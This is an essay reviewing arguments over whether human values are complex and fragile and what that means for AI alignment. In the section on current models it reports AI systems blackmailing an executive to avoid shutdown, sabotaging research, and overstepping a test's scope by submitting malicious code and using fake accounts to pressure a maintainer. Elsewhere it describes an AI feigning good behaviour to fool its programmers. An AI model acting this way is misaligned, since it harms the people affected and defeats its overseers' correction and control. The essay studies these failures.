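Even a perfect concept of a smile would not be enough. While the AI was weak, it could get smiles only by pleasing people, but once it was strong enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and copy them. A commenter added that an AI able to foresee this would have a much stronger reason to behave well at first, which is to fool its programmers.

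### Turner's objection

About sixteen years later, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued in the comments that *Magical Categories* had been proven wrong. Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of training a network on winning and losing games to make a chess program, but networks trained on chess games have since learned to play. Turner also bet that a large language model, a network trained to continue human text, would classify the molecular smiley case correctly, and when he tried one, it did. He concluded that the counting argument was wrong or at least irrelevant, because Yudkowsky had been too pessimistic about inductive bias.

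Paul Crowley replied that training rewarded the model for answers that human raters like, and that Yudkowsky would have expected such a model to give those answers. Others objected that this assumes language models aim at high ratings, an assumption Turner disputes. One pointed out that "what raters like" is itself a complicated human category. If training can't convey such categories, a model trained on ratings should produce strange text in new situations.

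Turner is right about the counting argument. The same enormous number applies to every successful image classifier, so it shows only that learners need a bias, as Yudkowsky said himself, and not that they usually generalise badly. The smiley test is weaker evidence, because the example had been online since 2006 and the model may well have read about it. A correct answer also doesn't reveal what a system would do if it could make molecular faces.

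### Barnett and value specification

GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, led the AI researcher Matthew Barnett to make a more careful argument. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) does *not* accuse Yudkowsky or his colleagues at MIRI of thinking that AIs would fail to understand human values. Barnett says they expected two things to be hard:

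- **Value specification:** producing a usable function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person does.
- **Motivation:** getting an AI to care about maximising that function.

Barnett thinks GPT-4 shows that value specification is easier than MIRI suggested. GPT-4 gives reasonable answers to ethical questions in a form anyone can read, whereas an AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent. It also usually does what people mean rather than what they literally say. Barnett expected that developers would soon be able to ask a successor whether any given outcome was good. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

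As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, he cites a 2017 talk by Nate Soares, then its executive director, about Mickey Mouse in *Fantasia*. Mickey enchants a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI, and blamed the flood on an objective that left out other things Mickey cared about.

Yudkowsky answered that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what humans approve of. He distinguishes an AI predicting human values from an AI preferring them, and regards only the second as a deep problem. He thinks complexity matters because it increases how much has to get into the AI's *preferences*. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be part of the machine if anyone could build it but don't bring it much closer. Barnett replied that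 he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting.

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a note to the top of *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He wrote that people were misrepresenting the post as a claim that superintelligences would find human values hard to understand. He explained that the post is about the algorithmic complexity of what an AI would need to *want*, and pointed out that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI.

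Barnett restated his case in a comment under the note. He argued that with a reliable function for rating outcomes, developers would need to make an AI care about that function, which is simple to point to, instead of about something complicated. Yudkowsky replied that the function has to exist physically somewhere. If it were a person pressing a button, the AI might find that drugging the person, or building a robot to seize the button, worked just as well. Barnett said this was a separate problem, and he was more hopeful about it because checking an AI's work is usually easier than doing it.

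Both are partly right about the history. Much of Yudkowsky's first reply rebuts claims that Barnett had explicitly said he wasn't making. But Yudkowsky's distinction between knowing and wanting is consistent with his older view that an AI's intelligence doesn't change its utility function. His claim that MIRI always meant preferences is harder to reconcile with *Magical Categories*, where he wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" and described category boundaries that training data can't fully convey. That is at least partly a claim about specification, and it looks weaker now.

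### How complexity is supposed to make alignment hard

Under Barnett's 2024 comment, another reader tried to spell out why the complexity of values should matter at all:

1. Attempts to write down what people want by hand fail, so human values must have a long description.
2. Whatever process builds an AI makes some goals more likely than others.
3. Nobody knows how to steer that process towards a specific goal.
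4. Without steering, goals with longer descriptions are less likely to result.
5. So an AI is unlikely to end up with human values.

The reader thought Barnett was answering a different argument, that complex values take more work to install because they are harder to point to. A short pointer would weaken that argument but not the numbered one.

Someone objected that the numbered argument hardly depends on the complexity of human values. A random choice among goals of *N* bits picks a particular one with probability 1 in 2^*N*. For a goal of only 100 bits, that is about 1 in 10^30, so chance would almost never produce human values even if they were very simple. Complexity would matter more if developers had partial control. If they could fix 100 bits and chance settled the rest, they could install a 100-bit goal every time, but a 120-bit goal only about once in a million attempts. The objector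 doubted that the premises describe real AI development, since training already produces very complicated functions, and the remaining difficulty is getting the right function to serve as the AI's values.

A commenter on Barnett's original post instead measured a goal's complexity by how much information it takes to pick out that goal, given everything the AI already knows. Better knowledge makes human values easier to pick out, but it does the same for other goals. As an invented example, suppose better knowledge shortens the description of human values from 1,000 bits to 30 and that of a rival goal from 990 to 20. If each extra bit halves a goal's chances, the rival is still about 1,000 times as likely. A rival goal could also survive training if an AI with that goal behaved well so that it could pursue the goal later.

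This is the best argument that complexity still matters, but it depends on the gap between human values and rival goals under real training methods, which nobody in the exchange measured. It also treats training as little more than a preference for short descriptions, whereas developers choose examples to favour some goals over others.

### Knowing and caring in current models

MIRI's side of this dispute often uses the slogan "the genie knows, but doesn't care", the title of a 2013 essay by Rob Bensinger of MIRI. Barnett takes it to mean that the genie cares very much about the objective its makers wrote, and not at all about what they meant. Language models don't start from a written objective of that kind, so the question for them is whether their judgements about right and wrong govern what they do. One commenter granted that current models care about human preferences, but doubted that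 they would still do so in new situations and under much stronger optimisation.

In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested how well such training carries over. In one of their fictional tests, an AI agent reads in company emails that it is about to be shut down and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models that blackmailed him often first wrote in their reasoning that this "could be considered blackmail".

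Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers trained it further on about 10,000 transcripts, or some 30 million tokens (words or pieces of words), in which an AI refuses temptations very similar to those in the tests. The rate fell only to 15%. It fell to about 3% when they had the AI in the transcripts reason more openly about its ethics while refusing, and to roughly 1% with about 85 million tokens of these transcripts.

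A set of only 3 million tokens did as well. It contains conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice, so it looks quite unlike the tests. The model trained on it also did better in a separate, broader audit than the models trained on imitations of the tests. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When the researchers left out this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%. In another experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

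The weak effect of the 10,000 refusals is the kind of failure *Magical Categories* predicts. The examples were correct, but the model didn't learn the general lesson from them. It did learn that lesson from a small set of advice examples that were quite different from the tests, probably because it already had the relevant moral concepts. That favours Barnett's view that existing knowledge makes values easier to install. It is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, since Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI would also pass its tests while it was weak. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't rule out harmful behaviour in other situations.

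Anthropic used these methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 on, but a later model, Mythos 5, failed badly in July 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had asked it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the test's scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In the worst case, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted.

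In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and compared the model's actions with its answers to direct questions. The model often attacked even in situations where it answered that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

This looks like knowing without caring, but Mythos 5 often reasoned during the task, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In those runs, the failure may lie partly in how the model formed its beliefs, or the model may have been rationalising an attack it was going to make anyway.

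Barnett's narrower claim depends on the model's answer to the direct question, which was right in these cases. Before each action, a developer could ask a separate copy of the model the same question and block any action it labels harmful. This check might have stopped these attacks, but it would be much less reliable against a far more capable system searching for actions the copy would approve.

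## Fun Theory and the claim that value is fragile

Yudkowsky thinks that an AI that learned nine tenths of what people value could still make a worthless world, depending on which values it missed. Judging that claim requires some idea of what a good future contains, which is the subject of the Fun Theory posts.

### What people would do all day

Yudkowsky's Fun Theory sequence tries to answer whether people would still want to get up in the morning if nobody had to work, fall ill or die. Yudkowsky (2002) had already raised the problem in *Fun Theory*, a short page that asks whether eternal life would be boring and whether people would ever run out of fun. *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) condenses the later sequence into advice for anyone imagining a better world.

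The opening post, "Prolegomena to a Theory of Fun", warns against judging a utopia by the moment people hear about it. A tired peasant would be delighted to learn that he'll never work again, but two months later he might be miserable. Believers are supposed to enjoy singing hymns in heaven, so none of them can say that it sounds dull. (A reader who had been to Bible college objected that the Book of Revelation puts the hymns earlier, during the apocalypse.)

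*Complex Novelty* (2008) starts with Peer, a character in Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City*. Peer lives as software and has a program that gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written over 300 comic operas and proved new mathematical results. His current passion is carving table legs, and he has carved 162,329 of them. Yudkowsky finds this horrifying because the latest leg teaches Peer nothing he hadn't learned from the others.

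Learning is fun, but it also uses up fun. Someone solving a first Rubik's Cube learns general ideas, such as a sequence of moves that swaps a few pieces and leaves the rest alone, and learns much less from a second cube. Cleverer minds learn faster, so they exhaust the same problems sooner, but Yudkowsky argues that they can also enjoy problems that used to be impossible for them, as humans enjoy a cube that no chimpanzee could understand. He thinks that even if the number of enjoyable problems grew only as N², where N is roughly the size of the mind in bits, there would be far more than anyone could use. As an invented example, N = 10^12 would give 10^24 problems, which would last about 3 × 10^16 years at one per second.

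The growth rate is a guess, which Yudkowsky supports with the Busy Beaver function, the longest time that a program of a given size can run before it stops. No single program can compute this for every size, so larger programs keep doing things that no earlier insight covers. He calls this argument suggestive rather than conclusive, and he acknowledges that few people would want to spend eternity studying slightly larger programs. One reader argued that once people run out of natural problems, solving another invented one is no better than carving a table leg.

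Novelty therefore can't be the whole answer. Making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so Yudkowsky would clear away drudgery to make room for better challenges. *Living By Your Own Strength* (2008) points out that hunter-gatherers made their own bows, baskets and flutes, while modern people depend on tools they don't understand. Fictional utopias tend to deepen this dependence, with more buttons whose effects are harder to understand. Yudkowsky would rather ask what the inhabitants could do with their own brains and bodies, or with tools they know how to build.

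Yudkowsky also wants relationships to stay difficult. Other people are among the most complicated things we deal with, and we understand them partly by sympathy, so dealing with them is unlike operating a machine. A perfect artificial partner would make life simpler, which he considers a loss. In his short story "Failed Utopia #4-2", an AI moves men and women to different planets and gives everyone a partner made to suit them. He considers this world a failure, as the title indicates, but readers disagreed about how bad it would be.

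More freedom can also make life worse. Having a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even to someone who refuses to take it. "Devil's Offers" gives an extreme case from John C. Wright's *Golden Oecumene* novels, where people constantly face offers of perfect virtual worlds and addictive pleasures. They can always say no, but that is little comfort when a single failure of willpower can be disastrous. Yudkowsky would put dangerous options behind correspondingly difficult locks rather than have a guardian forbid them all, because someone able to build a gun will know what happens when they pull the trigger.

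A kindly AI that arranged each person's life would raise a similar problem, because people would have nothing left to plan. Yudkowsky suggests choosing good rules at the start, the same for everyone, and then leaving individuals alone. He also thinks people would feel unnecessary beside vastly superior minds, as in Iain Banks's Culture novels. Either those minds should keep well away, or people's emotions would have to change so that this didn't bother them. He is much more wary of the second option because he considers tampering with people's minds far riskier than changing their surroundings.

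These proposals conflict with each other, and Yudkowsky leaves "the simultaneous solution" to the reader. Some also depend on present human psychology. For example, he thinks people suffer from comparing themselves with six billion others because their ancestors lived in bands of about 50. A redesigned mind might not suffer from the comparison. The posts make a good case that a world worth living in takes a long time to describe. They don't show that missing any one item would ruin it, since a world with too many shortcuts could still be much better than this one.

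### Three minds with one value missing

*Value is Fragile* makes the stronger claim, that losing a single value can be enough to ruin the future. The values an AI has to inherit include "metamorals", roughly the standards by which people revise their morals. Yudkowsky illustrates the danger with three minds that have almost all of human value:

1. The first lacks boredom. It finds one excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
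2. The second wants the right feelings without their objects. It feels that it has made a discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and has done none of these things.
3. The third doesn't value experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky isn't sure the third is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

The second mind's life needn't be monotonous. Scott Alexander (2024), in *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, imagines engineered bliss that mixes a parent's joy at a first child's birth with Einstein's excitement at glimpsing relativity, followed by a different mixture that afternoon. The engineers could also add a feeling of deep meaning. Anyone who still finds this life empty probably cares whether the discoveries are real, though many people may not care about that.

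### Would a mind without boredom keep exploring?

Readers have argued most about the first mind. Many suspect that boredom must be universal, since any agent has to divide its time between exploring new options and exploiting the best one so far. Suppose an agent has a million tries to spend on 1,000 experiences and needs ten tries to judge each one. Judging them all takes 10,000 tries, or 1% of the total. If the agent cares only about getting the highest score, it will spend the other 990,000 on the best experience it found.

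*In Praise of Boredom* (2009) argues that a paperclip maximiser would do a lot of research at first, do less as the discoveries became less useful, and then use the best known method over and over. People, by contrast, tire of replaying one level of a video game, even if the pixels are a slightly different shade each time, though they don't tire of breathing or thinking. Yudkowsky concludes that people want a steady supply of novelty at a middle level, between the basic processes that keep them going and the values that make them who they are. They now want novelty for its own sake, whatever evolutionary use this taste once had.

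Critics reply that the world keeps changing. One commenter wrote that spiders, sea urchins and most fish tolerate extreme monotony, while parrots, dogs and humans suffer from it. Animals in the second group tend to live longer and cope with more varied conditions, so they have to learn. The commenter argued that if minds go on competing in a changing world, those that stop exploring will lose.

If, in the same illustration, the best experience changes every 100,000 plays and the agent has to retest all 1,000 each time, exploring takes up 10% of its plays. If the best experience changes every 20,000 plays, exploring takes up half. So competition could keep a mind inquisitive, but only about things that help it compete, and only while it has rivals. It might study better weapons or more efficient ways to make paperclips and never look for new music. The commenter accepted that Yudkowsky's conclusion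 fits an AI that quickly outgrows all competition.

In a comment on *In Praise of Boredom*, Hanson asked whether this was the human idea of boredom or just Yudkowsky's. Many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and want a new car or a promotion for the status. Another reader contrasted people who enjoy thousands of races in *Mario Kart* with people who must have the new *Final Fantasy*. Someone replied to Hanson that even a routine life varies far more than a repeated game level does. That seems right, and it is enough to settle the extreme case, since few people would choose to relive one identical hour forever, but it doesn't establish how much novelty most people would miss.

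### Do values add or multiply?

How much worse a future is without one of our values depends on how those values combine. Suppose a future has ten components of value, each scored from 0 to 1. The scores below are invented.

| Scores | Total if components add (average) | Total if components multiply |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

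Yudkowsky's claim holds only if at least a few components of value multiply. This is most plausible for consciousness, because love and enjoyment seem to need someone who feels them. Humour looks more additive. *31 Laws of Fun* says a world without laughter would be sad, but a sad world can still have a lot of good in it. MacAskill (2025) also treats value as a product of factors when he argues in *Better Futures* that a near-ideal future is fragile.

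Even if the components of value multiply, neglecting one ruins the total only if something pushes that component close to zero. A powerful AI might do this without hostility. It has a reason to take all the matter and energy that go into a value it ignores, because it could use them for one it cares about. A weaker AI would leave more of the world unchanged.

### Extreme optimisation, and other people

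In *An even deeper atheism*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) takes Yudkowsky's broader lesson to be that extreme optimisation for a slightly wrong utility function tends to produce worthless or horrible outcomes. The closest he has seen to a formal argument for this is *extremal Goodhart*, a variant of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it.

Two utility functions may agree about all the outcomes people normally consider. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, where the functions may disagree. If they do, the fact that an outcome is the best possible by the wrong function is no evidence of its value by the right one, so its expected value is about that of a random arrangement of matter.

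Carlsmith borrows Scott Alexander's comparison of utility functions to San Francisco's train lines. All the lines follow the same route between Balboa Park and West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which you take. Further on, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs. Carlsmith doesn't think this is a proof, since someone would still have to say when and why two utility functions start to favor different outcomes.

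He then points out that the argument applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of his friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss, or with wonderful experiences inside a machine that cut them off from reality. If they still thought so on reflection, Yudkowsky's examples imply that a future optimised for their values would be worth almost nothing. Classical utilitarians, who want to maximise happiness minus suffering, agree on most everyday questions with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Classical utilitarians could even disagree among themselves about exactly which kind of pleasure to mass-produce.

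One reply is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough, which extrapolated volition already assumes. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. He doesn't believe that people are paperclip maximisers relative to each other, and he expects that many of them, given such power, would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. But if a future shaped by one person's values can be good by another's despite their differences, a future shaped by an AI's values may also be good despite some differences from ours. Someone who thinks value is fragile has to explain why differences between humans are so much safer than differences between humans and AIs.

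### How small is a small mistake?

Katja Grace, who studies the likely effects of advanced AI, made a related objection in *But exactly how complex and fragile?* (2019). She argues that the usual examples leave out a value entirely rather than getting it slightly wrong. They also depend on an AI taking over suddenly and keeping its first values forever. If AI gains influence gradually, people can keep correcting it, and the outcome depends on whether they correct it faster than its influence grows.

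The discussion under Grace's post included a comparison between values and faces. Forgetting to tell an AI that consciousness is good is like leaving nostrils out of a written description of a face. A system that learns from photographs doesn't make that sort of mistake. Its faces may be slightly off, but they are still recognisable as faces. Similarly, a future with slightly wrong values might still be recognisably good.

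In the most popular reply, John Wentworth said that nobody knows how to measure "slightly". Two descriptions of value that look close together to an AI might be disastrously different to a human. As a test, another commenter proposed finding the image that a trained classifier rates as most cat-like. Optimising an image this way usually produces noise and meaningless patterns.

This fits extremal Goodhart, and it doesn't conflict with the success of networks that generate faces, because those networks produce typical faces while the cat test searches for the single highest score. The comparison with faces is therefore reassuring about an AI that acts in fairly ordinary ways, but much less so about one that looks for the best possible universe by its own standards. Others in the discussion hoped to build AIs that don't optimise so hard or that ask permission before doing anything drastic.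 Either approach would make a mistake about values less harmful.

### Hanson's objection

In a 2009 comment on "Value is Fragile", Hanson wrote that he had considered all of Yudkowsky's posts and still rejected their grand conclusion. He asked whether the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that it only looks lucky because humans judge the result of their evolution by the values that evolution gave them.

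Yudkowsky returned to the argument in September 2025 in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, written with Nate Soares. The book compares training an AI to evolution. Knowing how natural selection worked wouldn't have let anyone predict that humans would like ice cream or sucralose, an artificial sweetener. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that engineers likewise can't predict what a trained AI will want once it is powerful, and that killing humanity would help it get most of the things it might want.

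Hanson (2025) replies in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* that this argument proves too much. Selection and training will change humanity's descendants as well, so the same reasoning implies that they will be joyless and will kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people told him that AIs are different because they would change faster, or because human desires are less pliable. Hanson thinks culture makes human desires quite pliable, and he doesn't see why the speed of change in clock time should matter.

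A comment under the review compares minds to engines. Most ways of banging iron together don't make a working engine, and random changes to a car's blueprint will ruin the car, but a competent engineer can still improve it. Similarly, beings who love fun can create others who love fun, but only if they do it deliberately.

The comparison explains why some changes are safer than others, but much cultural change is closer to drift than to engineering. The main protection for the next few generations is that they will grow up with human brains. That protection would weaken for descendants who redesign their own minds, and in their case Hanson's parallel with AI is hard to dismiss.

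### Would alien values be so bad?

Other critics accept that an AI's values would be alien and don't mind. In 2009 Yudkowsky imagined one who looked forward to a galaxy full of agents quite unlike humans, absorbed in their own goals. This critic called it bigoted to tie the future to human prejudices. Yudkowsky said he would welcome such a galaxy, including people whose life stories he could never understand. But he thought it would come about only if things went right, because wanting the future to hold many kinds of conscious, curious beings is itself a value, which only some humans have and a paperclip maximiser doesn't.

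Yudkowsky allowed that some non-human things might have value. In the comments he rated an evolved alien species as highly likely to have something like pleasure and pain, moderately likely to have human-style boredom, and unlikely to have a sense of humour. He rated a paperclip maximiser medium, low and low on the same three traits.

In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* (2025), an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares answer people such as Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, who had asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed everyone and took over. They reply that they care about minds of every kind and want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once it understands how. Their argument resembles the paradox of tolerance. They argue that if a mind that doesn't value diversity gets absolute power, it will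 probably use up the resources that other civilisations need, so anyone who wants a diverse universe has a reason not to give it that power.

The supplement includes a parable by Soares about an engineer who feels safe because an AI's values will surely be complex. The AI kills humanity and the young alien civilisations nearby, then fills galaxies with puppet shows that nobody watches, in which no two puppets ever say the same thing.

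This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that complicated goals are enough. It doesn't settle the matter for someone who cares mainly about happiness, because Soares stipulates that the AI and its puppets feel nothing. He and Yudkowsky think that a machine could feel joy if its makers carefully gave it that ability, but wouldn't by default. Hanson thinks joy is probably common among minds. If he is right, an AI indifferent to human values might still fill the universe with beings who enjoy their lives, and a cosmopolitan could reasonably see some value in that, even while mourning the people it killed.
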